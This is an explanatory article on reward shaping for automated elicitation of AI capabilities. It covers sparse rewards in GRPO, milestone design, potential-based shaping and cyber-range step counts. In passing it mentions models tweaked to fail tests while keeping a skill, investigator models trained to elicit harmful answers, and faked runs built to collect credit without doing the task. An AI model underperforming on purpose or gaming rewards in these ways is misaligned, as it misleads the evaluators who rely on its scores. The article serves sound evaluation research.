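# Reward shaping in automated elicitation of model capabilities

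## Why searches miss capabilities that rarely show

Reward shaping is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. The designer rewards partial progress as well as finishing the task, so that the program can learn before its first full success. Evaluators of AI models use the technique in automated elicitation, where a program searches for the prompts, tools or training that bring out an ability in a model. These searches often find nothing because success is rare, and partial credit can help them make progress. It can also distort the capability level that the evaluators report.

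### Evaluation and elicitation

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated computer network. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then test whether a new model has any of them. The results inform decisions about safeguards, further development and release. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, pointed out in an early 2025 call for research proposals that such arrangements depend on the quality of the tests. A developer may promise to pause training or improve security if a model crosses some threshold, but the promise has no effect if the test misses the capability.

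A model's score depends on how hard the evaluators try. Elicitation is the work they do after training to bring out what the model can do: writing better prompts, giving it a command line, sampling many answers and keeping the best, or placing it in a scaffold, a program that feeds it tool outputs and prompts it for the next step. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, likens the gains from such techniques to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. That range describes model performance in general, so it can't be used to correct the score on any one task, but it gives a sense of how much a low-effort evaluation could underestimate a model.

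In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, made an early attempt to turn this work into a procedure. METR wanted to score the abilities that someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work on the model, because someone may steal or fine-tune the model, many users may try many clever prompts, and a developer may have tweaked the model to fail the specific test while it keeps the underlying skill. Under the guidelines, evaluators improve prompts, scaffolds and training on a development set of tasks, measure on a separate test set, and then sort the remaining failures. A "spurious" failure has an easy, general fix, as when the model refuses on ethical grounds or a bug truncates its instructions, and evaluators may repair it even at test time. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, stays in the results if honest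 effort on the development set did not remove it. "Tradeoffs", where a fix for one kind of task may hurt performance on another, can count as either spurious or real. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them to run a full evaluation.

Sorting failures by cause matters when success is rare. A model that completes a task once in 1,000 attempts may be refusing the other 999 times, or it may be getting one hard step wrong each time. The success count is the same in both cases, so researchers have to read the transcripts to tell which is happening.

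Practice has since become more formal. Researchers at the AI Security Institute now work through a checklist that covers baselines, pilot studies and data leakage, and they report negative results along with positive ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI requires elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do. In-house teams that follow these practices may still miss capabilities. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) note that a model's capabilities are difficult to bound and propose opening the work to outsiders as a complement to in-house elicitation.

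### The parts of an automated search

An automated search takes over some of the trial and error. A searcher, which can be a program or a model, generates candidates, such as a new prompt or a change to the scaffold. The target model, whose capability or behaviour the evaluators want to measure, makes an attempt under each candidate. A judge, which may be a unit test or another language model, scores the attempt, and the score becomes the reward. An update then makes the searcher more likely to generate candidates like those that scored well, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out.

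In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) built a search of this kind over prompts. They trained "investigator" models to write prompts that induce a specified behaviour in a target model, such as a false statement or a harmful answer. Training changed the investigator's weights but not the target's. The investigators succeeded every time on a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, and they induced hallucinations at an 85% rate.

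The search can also run over scaffolds, which differ in the tools they offer or in how they break up a long task, and over weights, where evaluators fine-tune the target model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model under test, so the searcher and the target are the same model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes prompting or scaffolding a model from fine-tuning it for a particular dangerous task. Prompting and scaffolding are convenient because evaluators can use one model for many evaluations. Fine-tuning needs a separate run for each capability, and a shortage of reward harms it most visibly.

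Evaluators also have to choose what the search measures. They may want to know whether the model can do the task at all, or whether its safeguards can be made to fail. FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report both, and that most report only one. To measure capability, developers often use a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. In July 2026 Anthropic described an influence-campaign evaluation on two versions of its model Opus 5. The helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, and the fully trained version continued to refuse. A search against the fully trained version alone would have produced refusals without showing whether the model could do the task. Two months later the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic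 associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, on an evaluation that the company considered saturated.

An ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts may also be of little use to someone who cannot recognise the good attempt, whereas a prompt that defeats a safeguard may work again on the first try even if it took 1,000 attempts to find.

### What rare success costs

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is 1 in 1,000, that average is 1,000 attempts, but a search of that length still has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of producing no successes.

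| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts to first success | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one | Chance that 64 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 99.4% |

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single task it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Evaluators do not know p, and if they substitute the observed success rate, the result is on average too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased estimate. Evaluators generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to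 choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized samples that contain no correct attempt. The reported figure is the average of these estimates over all tasks. If c is zero, the estimate is zero regardless of n.

Their results with Codex, an early code-writing model, show how much the solve rate depends on k, the number of attempts. Codex solved 0.02% of competition-level programming problems with one attempt and 3.23% with 1,000. If every problem had had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 1,000 attempts would have solved about 18% of them. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in a small group of problems, and the success rate on most of the others must have been far below the average, perhaps zero. This makes an average success rate a poor guide to how long a search on a particular task will take.

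Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely sample on that scale. The Future of Life Institute found practices in developers' reports such as pass@5 on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that succeeds at a given task once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

An evaluator needs to know a search's sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds a terminal success when the target model can produce one. A terminal success is full completion of the task under a criterion that the evaluators fixed before the search. If the search only repeats the same attempt N times, its sensitivity is pass@N. For a model that succeeds on 1 in 1,000 attempts on average, that is 63% after 1,000 attempts. A search that learns ought to do better, since each update should raise p, the probability that an attempt succeeds.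 But it learns from reward, and a sparse reward, which is zero on nearly every attempt, gives it almost nothing to learn from.

### When every attempt in a group fails

The problem is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. For each question, GRPO samples a group of outputs, 64 in that paper, and assigns each one a reward. It calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly the update makes that output more or less likely.

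If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, a single success among 64 outputs gets an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13, so the update strongly reinforces the successful output. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. A separate term in the formula still penalises drift from the starting model, but it provides no information about the task. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 94% of groups contain no successes (0.999^64), and the search needs about 16 groups on average to reach one that does. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, calls the set of such problems the dead zone.

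A group of G attempts carries a signal only if it contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G at success rate p. *DRIFT* (2026) requires at least 80% of groups to be mixed, which gives success rates between roughly 0.18 and 0.82, corresponding to groups of eight. With groups of 64, the lower limit falls to about 0.025, still 25 times the rate in the example. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no correct attempts correlated strongly with worse model performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). Weaker models also fail more often, so the correlation alone does not show that groups without successes hold learning back, though the arithmetic gives good reason to expect it.

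Some remedies leave the reward unchanged. The search can discard empty groups and sample again, but, as Beliaev points out, filtering cannot produce a correct attempt where the model has none. Larger groups help only in proportion to their size: at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group needs nearly 700 attempts for an even chance of one success. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) makes a more interesting proposal, which is to drop the group average and assign +1 to every success and −1 to every failure. The paper proves that groups of failures then push, on average, towards a higher chance of at least one success per group. All-fail groups are therefore useless only when the update compares attempts with the group average, and other update rules can learn from them. At very low success rates, however, the benefit is slight. The average push is proportional to the slope of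 p, and when one output in 1,000 succeeds, that slope depends on outputs the search almost never samples. A single group of 64 failures moves the searcher away from those attempts but gives little indication of what to try instead.

### The reward that guides and the criterion that decides

Reward shaping changes what the judge rewards. Suppose a task has three consecutive stages and the model has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each, so it finishes once in 1,000 attempts. If the judge also rewards a milestone it can check, completing the first stage, the chance that all 64 attempts in a group earn nothing drops from 94% to 0.1%. Nearly every group then includes some attempts that score higher than others. If the updates raise the first stage's pass rate to 1 in 2 and leave the other rates unchanged, the model finishes once in 200 attempts, and full successes become frequent enough for the search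 to learn from them too. This assumes that progress on the first stage is progress towards finishing the task, which may not hold if the milestone is badly chosen.

The shaped search rewards failed attempts, which *CoRPO* (2025) treats as a defect. When rewards are graded, GRPO gives a failed attempt a positive advantage if it scores above the group's average. On hard tasks, where most attempts fail, training can therefore reinforce plainly wrong answers. The paper holds that a failed attempt should never receive a positive signal. Shaping relies on that signal, since before the first success there is nothing else to reinforce. The objection still matters, because a search can move to better failures and get stuck there. An evaluator who counted those failures as evidence of capability would then report progress on a task that the model had never completed.

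The reward that guides a search must therefore be separate from the criterion that decides what evaluators report. The reward can be generous, approximate and open to revision while the search runs, but the criterion has to stay fixed. Earlier work on the programming benchmark that Chen and colleagues used had also reported the share of unit tests each program passed, because so few programs passed them all. Chen and colleagues counted only programs that passed every test. Beliaev keeps the same separation in training. The method shows the model the opening of a correct solution, adjusts the length of that opening so that about half the attempts succeed, and withdraws it before training ends. The reported accuracy counts only problems that the trained model solves without an opening.

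## Writing milestones and graded scores for partial progress

A milestone helps a search only if reaching it makes completing the full task more likely. Evaluators can make mistakes in choosing a milestone or in checking whether a run has reached it. If they check for the wrong evidence, they may reward a run that has achieved nothing or miss one that is nearly finished.

### From terminal success back to milestones

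Evaluators should write the check for terminal success first and test it on a known correct solution. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, verified a working solution for each of their simulated security tasks before testing any model. Without that step, repeated failures might only mean that the task was impossible.

The next step is to list the states a run passes through on its way to success. A state is a fact about the environment or about what the model has seen, such as "the saved table holds the right values". An action, such as "the model ran the conversion script", makes a poor milestone because the script may do nothing useful and another model may reach the same state without it. Shao and colleagues credit a checkpoint only when evidence of it appears in the record of the run, such as in a command's output, so an attempt alone receives no credit. Their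 environments also generate fresh values for each task instance, which makes the evidence hard to produce by guessing.

Some of the listed states are necessary, meaning that every successful run must pass through them, while others are only usual. Evaluators can test whether a state is necessary by trying to finish the task without it. If they succeed, rewarding that state will bias the search towards one route over the others. A plain list is too simple for tasks with many routes. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, uses attack trees, which are diagrams that encode each step's preconditions and its dependence on other steps. In such a tree, a state is necessary only if every route to the goal includes it.

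A program should check each milestone that leaves evidence it can read, such as a file's contents or a test result. For the rest, evaluators need a language-model judge with a rubric, a list of written criteria. It helps if each criterion is a yes-or-no question about something visible in the transcript, and if the judge must quote the passage that decided its answer, so that a person can quickly check a sample of the answers.

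Before the search starts, evaluators should test all the checks on runs whose quality they already know. These include good runs, which finish the task, ideally by several routes. The checks should register every necessary milestone in each of them. The set also includes bad runs, which wander or stall and should earn little, and faked runs, which evaluators write themselves to try to collect credit without doing the work. If the checks change later, evaluators can use the same runs to see whether the new version is better.

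### A worked example

Suppose the target model has a command line on an isolated machine that holds a few dozen files, one of which contains sensor readings in an obsolete format. The model has to save a converted table at a named location and report the total of the readings. The readings and a batch number are random in each run, and the instructions give the column headings and ask for the batch number in every row. Terminal success requires a table with no wrong rows and a total that matches the evaluators' own. A first draft of the milestones might look like this:

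| Milestone | Check | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Data found | The batch number appears in command output or in the saved table | Yes |
| Format guide read | The guide's text appears in command output | No, since a model can work out the format from the data |
| Table saved | A file with the right headings exists at the named location | Yes |
| Rows correct | Every row matches the evaluators' own conversion | Yes |

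The evaluators then test the draft milestones on three runs. A good run finishes the task without opening the guide, so it passes only three of the four milestones. An honest but unfinished run finds the data and works out half of the conversion, but runs out of time before saving anything, so it passes one. A faked run prints the guide and saves a table with the right headings but no data. It passes two, so it ranks above the honest, unfinished one.

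A run must pass "Table saved" to succeed, but it can pass without making any progress. The evaluators can fix this by requiring at least a tenth of the rows to match their own conversion. They can also stop rewarding "Format guide read" but keep recording it, because it may help explain failures. With these changes, the good run passes all three scored milestones, the honest run passes one and the faked run passes none. The criterion for terminal success has not changed. The evaluators decide separately how much reward each milestone should carry.

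### Choosing a form of score

Evaluators can turn partial progress into a number in several ways:

| Form | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered milestones: the furthest state reached | Tasks with essentially one route | Runs that take another route score too low |
| Step count: the number of listed steps completed | Long tasks with many small steps | Easy steps count as much as hard ones |
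| Rubric score: a judge's marks against written criteria | Open-ended work such as plans and reports | The judge may reward answers that only look good |
| Continuous error measure: distance from a correct answer | Tasks with a known answer | The error can shrink while the answer remains useless |
| Progress function written by a language model | Environments whose state a program can read | Mistakes in the generated code are easy to miss |

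Ordered milestones are the easiest to interpret, because the score shows where a run stopped. But this works only if runs reach the states in a fixed order, and Shao and colleagues note that their checkpoints are not always reached in order. Recording each milestone separately is safer, because evaluators can then compute either the furthest state or the number of milestones reached. Shao and colleagues also cite *Odysseys*, a benchmark that uses rubrics to grade partial completion of long web tasks.

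Having a language model write progress functions saves labour. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues gave a language model a short task description, a list of the features that describe the environment's state, and a library of helper functions. The model then wrote a program that splits the task into sub-tasks and returns a number for progress on each. For a robot that has to swing a cup by its handles, one number might track the grip and another the cup's rotation.

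Sarukkai and colleagues warn that if the reward is simply the sum of these numbers, small mistakes in it often stop the robot from learning. They instead used the numbers to count the robot's visits to each state, and rewarded it for reaching rarely visited ones. On 20 simulated two-handed tasks, their method performed 4% better than Eureka, an earlier system in which the language model writes the whole reward, and needed a twentieth as many candidate reward functions.

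The result may not carry over to elicitation. A simulated robot's state is a list of measurements, but a language model working at a command line produces text and files, which a generated function has more ways to score wrongly. A search rewarded for reaching rare states can also keep finding new ways to fail. Evaluators should test generated functions on the same good, bad and faked runs they use to test handwritten checks.

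### Step counts when no model finishes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Every earlier model would have scored zero if only finishing counted, but counting steps showed differences between them. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and the other models in the comparison, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, averaged fewer.

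Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6, but most of the gain came from the three runs it completed. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, while the other seven averaged only about 18, not far above the older model. One possible reason is that the later steps are easier once a model has passed some difficult point in the middle. Evaluators should publish the step count for each run alongside the average, because the average alone can't show this pattern.

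In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI plots steps completed against tokens (pieces of text) processed, up to 100 million. The April results were still improving at that limit, so step counts are comparable only at equal token budgets. The networks also have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

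AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", concerns industrial control systems. The April checkpoint could not complete it, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computing. The newer checkpoint completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Failures that come before the skill

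Shao and colleagues built their method around failures of that kind. For each skill, they identify a gating checkpoint, the earliest point at which a model has what it needs to use that skill. They report the share of all runs that succeed, the share that reach the checkpoint, and the success rate among runs that reach it. Their four tasks test whether a model can reuse a secret it found earlier, reuse a value it saw earlier, recover when its preferred approach fails, and decide what to do after an ambiguous result.

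The task on reusing a value is the most tightly controlled. A model has to find the value, complete 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then use the value to obtain the final result. The task has ten checkpoints, and the model passes the gating checkpoint when the exact value appears in front of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15. The value appeared in only 6 of Flash's runs, and Flash succeeded in 5 of those. Nine of its ten failures therefore happened before it had anything to reuse, so its low success rate mostly reflects failure to find the value, not failure to reuse it.

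In the transcripts, Flash seemed to keep trying to log in to one service when it should have explored the others. To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues ran the model on 92 new instances of the task under three conditions: with a hint about which protocol each service used, with an uninformative placebo message of the same length, and with no message. Among the 87 instances with valid runs for both messages, Flash saw the value in 95% of runs with the hint and 66% with the placebo. The outcomes differed on 32 instances, and on 29 of those Flash saw the value only with the hint (p = 0.0000026). Across all three conditions, Flash completed the task in 98% of the runs in which it saw the value.

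Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment, unchanged, on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the effect reversed. The newer model saw the value in 79% of runs with the hint and 99% with the placebo. It also succeeded in only 36% of the runs in which it saw the value. They did not establish why it failed in the rest.

Milestones in a shaped search can therefore go out of date. A reward for seeing the value would have given the older model something to learn from, but the newer model would need milestones later in the task. If 99% of attempts pass a milestone, about half of all groups of 64 will contain only passes, and in those groups the milestone gives GRPO nothing to compare. Evaluators can find out where to place milestones with a pilot of a few dozen runs. In the study's other tasks, partial credit would have been of little use for recovering from a failed approach, which all 30 runs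 did, or for reaching the second ambiguous result on which a planned comparison depended, which none of 20 runs did.

Testing each stage as a separate task can overstate what a model does in a longer one, which is a good reason to check milestones inside complete runs, even if separate tests seem simpler. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the heights of simulated blocks from noisy measurements. Most did reasonably well when this was the whole task and much worse when it was part of building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap may have changed.

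### Smooth scores and sudden success

Continuous error measures have a longer history and were part of a dispute about "emergent abilities". Researchers had reported tasks on which small language models scored near zero and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps resulted from the choice of metric.

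Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each right with probability q. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is q^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − q). For a five-token answer, raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the expected errors steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but raises the chance of a perfect answer from 3% to 17% to 59%. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but arithmetic tests on OpenAI's GPT-3 family fitted the pattern. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump with model size, whereas the number of edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy.

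They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, two accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed, and both give each answer either full credit or none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that a benchmark reports the probability that an underlying score exceeds a threshold, and that this probability can change sharply while the score changes smoothly. Completing the task is also such a threshold, so a graded score can show changes that a count of successes misses.

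Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all jumps were illusions, and later work found some that remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models of three sizes through training and tested them on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. On one set, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell to about 2.2, after which accuracy rose. The probability that the models assigned to the correct option followed the same pattern.

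A third metric, the Brier score, is the squared error of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. It did improve before the turning point, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. Presumably the models had become less confident in wrong answers without getting any better at finding right ones. A search that used the Brier score as its reward would have rewarded this change, so evaluators should set the zero point of a continuous score at the level expected from guessing.

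A rising probability for the correct answer can also mislead. Multiple-choice results depend on how probability moves among the wrong options too, and a model can still choose a wrong option if that option gains even more (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). Similarly, when every part of an answer has to be right, the average error can fall while the model remains very unlikely to get one part right. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the error on the worst token in each answer, averaged over the test questions. Even on this continuous measure, models trained to do addition fell into two clusters across training runs.

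The evidence since then is mixed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-evaluation of several thousand models that found no classic sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that metrics explain some, but not all, of the reported jumps. So evaluators can't assume that a graded score will start to rise before the first terminal success. They can check whether it does on a similar but easier task, or on the same task with a stronger model, where successes are common enough to show whether higher partial scores go with them.

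## Adding partial credit without changing what the search seeks

Once the milestones pass their tests, evaluators have to decide how to reward them. The obvious way is to give an attempt a bonus for each milestone it reaches, whether or not it finishes the task. If the bonuses are too large, the search may do best by collecting them and never finishing. Reinforcement learning has had a remedy since 1999, but it has no effect under one of the most common ways of training language models.

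### How a kept bonus picks the wrong policy

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and a search looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. Suppose a task has four milestones but gives a reward of 1 only for terminal success. Policy A always passes three milestones and never finishes. Policy B takes another route that passes none of the milestones and succeeds 5% of the time. The average reward is 0.05 for B and 0 for A.

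If a policy keeps a bonus of b for each milestone, A earns 3b and overtakes B when 3b exceeds 0.05, or when b is above about 0.017. A bonus of 0.1 is small compared with a reward of 1, but it makes A six times as rewarding as B. The search would then end on a policy that never succeeds, and the evaluators might conclude that the model cannot do the task.

Shaping can lower the success rate by no more than the total bonus on offer, because a policy that succeeds less often than the best available one can have the highest shaped reward only if bonuses make up the difference. To protect a capability that appears once in 1,000 attempts, all the bonuses together would have to come to less than 0.001.

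### Taking the credit back at the end

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is potential-based shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, set out the method and its conditions. A potential function Φ gives each state a number that says how close it is to terminal success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

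F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Progress earns reward, and losing ground costs about as much as gaining it had earned.

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes a few lines. If an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, … s_T, its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

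In the total shaping reward, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The proof in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, leaves the same remainder. If the final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). A policy can't affect where an attempt starts, so every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

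With γ = 1 and a potential of 0.1 for each milestone passed, the two policies earn the following:

| Reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal success only | 0 | 0.05 |
| Kept bonus of 0.1 per milestone | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Potential of 0.1 per milestone, zero at the end | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.05 |

B stays ahead however large the potential is. The table also shows why the final state needs potential zero, a condition for finite episodes that Müller and Kudenko credit to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Without it, A would keep its 0.3, and potential-based shaping would be the same as a kept bonus. The condition must hold however an attempt ends, including when it runs out of time or tokens.

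The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to overlook. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) checked the theorem on a three-state problem where the best policy earns 0.9, and reported a shaped value of 0.71 with a potential of 1 in every state. A final potential of zero would have given 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the calculation left it at 1. The best policy remained the best in all four of the paper's tests, but the theorem did not guarantee that. In the same problem, a final potential below about −1.7 would make it better never to finish.

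Müller and Kudenko add a practical limit on the size of the potential. The last step of a successful attempt earns the terminal reward minus the potential of the state before it. With a terminal reward of 1, they cap the potential at 0.9 so that the reward for that step stays positive.

### Potentials that change during the search

Evaluators may want to revise a potential while the search runs, since milestones that were rare can become routine. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. But in *Length Value Model*, a paper on predicting how much text a model has left to write, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) caution that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy, and they advise freezing the potential.

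The proof suggests how to reconcile the two. The middle terms cancel as long as the number added on reaching a state equals the number subtracted on leaving it. If a language-model judge supplies the potential, evaluators should score each state once per attempt and reuse that score, because a second call may return a different number. They should also fix the starting potential at zero and make any changes to the scoring between updates, never during an attempt.

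### Why whole-episode updates cancel the shaping

GRPO, the method that compares each attempt with its group's average, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, computed from the attempt's total reward. With γ = 1, potential-based shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every total. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so each total and the group average shift by the same constant, and the advantages do not change. A group of failures still gives no signal, however close some of the attempts came to succeeding. Zhang and colleagues argue, for text generation, that all outputs from the same starting point receive the same offset. Subtracting the group average then cancels that offset.

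Shaping can be worse than no shaping if its discount doesn't match the one used in training. Suppose evaluators copy the formula with γ = 0.99, but their training code adds up rewards without discounting. Each step at potential Φ then lowers the attempt's total reward by 0.01Φ. An attempt that holds three milestones worth 0.1 each for 20 steps loses 0.06, while an attempt that reached no milestones loses nothing. If every attempt in a group failed, GRPO would push the search away from the better one.

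Potential-based shaping can help only if individual steps receive their own credit. If a failed attempt passes one milestone, the shaping adds +b to the reward at that step and −b at the end. The total is zero, but an update that credits steps separately can reinforce the step that passed the milestone. Separate credit doesn't help if each step's credit includes all later rewards, because from any state the remaining shaping rewards add up to minus the current potential, whatever the model does next. The benefit comes from counting rewards only a few steps ahead, or from using a learned estimate of the value of later steps.

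In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two sets of text-based tasks, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). For each task, they built an ordered list of milestones from the task description and one successful run, and a frozen model judged how far along the list an agent had got. To look less far ahead, they discounted later rewards more steeply than the shaping formula does, by an extra factor ρ. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the potential one step ahead counts for half, the next for a quarter, and so on, so the middle terms no longer cancel.

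Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO using terminal rewards alone, in all six combinations of model and environment. The largest gain was in ScienceWorld, from 66.4% to 74.7%, although the judge placed agents on the correct rung only 70% of the time there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the guarantee. Unlike the baseline, the method both adds the potentials and credits each step separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the milestones.

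Credit for individual steps may also fail to speed up learning. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for mathematics problems that works much like a potential difference. They cut each solution into six segments, estimated the chance of a correct answer at each cut by sampling continuations, and credited each segment with the change. When they added this credit to GRPO at a low weight, accuracy stayed within 3 points of plain GRPO after the same number of updates. At the highest weight, it was 12.4 points lower, even though the updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update. The guarantee covers only which policy is best under the shaped reward, not whether training will reach it.

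The estimates also took a lot of compute. Continuations used 91% of the generated tokens, and at equal token counts the method finished 14.3 points behind. Checking milestones with a program would avoid most of that compute.

### What happens to kept bonuses in a group

Bonuses that an attempt keeps do not cancel out when attempts are compared within a group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) derives this for rewards that depend on answer length, showing that a term added to the task reward affects the advantages even when the task reward barely distinguishes the attempts. Multiplying the task reward by the bonus does not have this effect, because if every attempt scores zero on the task, every product is zero too. An evaluator who needs a signal before the first success must therefore add the bonus.

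But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the bonus stops mattering when every attempt fails. Take a group of eight failures, four following policy A and four following B. The A attempts each earn 3b and the B attempts earn nothing, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1.5b. The A attempts get an advantage of +1 and the B attempts −1, whether b is 0.1 or 0.0001. A bonus small enough to keep B ahead on expected reward can therefore still push the search towards A as strongly as a large bonus would in every group without a success. If B succeeds 5% of the time, even a group of eight B attempts has no success about 66% of the time.

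Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found this effect in training. Agents built on Qwen3 language models earned a reward when their predictions of the next observation improved. The reward was calculated as a difference, as in potential-based shaping, and could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for success. All eleven runs that kept this reward with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly in familiar situations and completing almost no tasks. Reducing the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference.

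When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success at the end of training was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for an agent with no prediction reward. With neither the division nor the prediction reward, it was 52.6%. Removing the division had prevented the collapse, and the prediction reward had added nothing measurable. Most of these comparisons come from single runs, and accurate prediction is a weaker sign of progress than a well-tested milestone. The cancellation, however, follows from simple algebra and applies to any bonus. Evaluators who use kept bonuses with GRPO should subtract the group average but not divide by the standard deviation.

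### One-time bonuses, per-step bonuses, fading and curricula

Evaluators who train on whole-episode totals have to give up the guarantee or change the task. The options compare as follows:

| Method | Signal when a whole group fails | Effect on the best policy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | None with whole-episode credit | Unchanged | Wasted effort if the update ignores single steps |
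| One-time kept bonus | Yes | Can change if the bonuses are large | The search settles for milestones |
| Per-step bonus | Yes | Often changes | Attempts drag on to collect more |
| Fading bonus | Yes, until it reaches zero | Restored once the bonus is gone | The search has already settled |
| Curriculum of easier tasks | Depends on the easier tasks | Unchanged on the full task | Skill on easy versions may not carry over |

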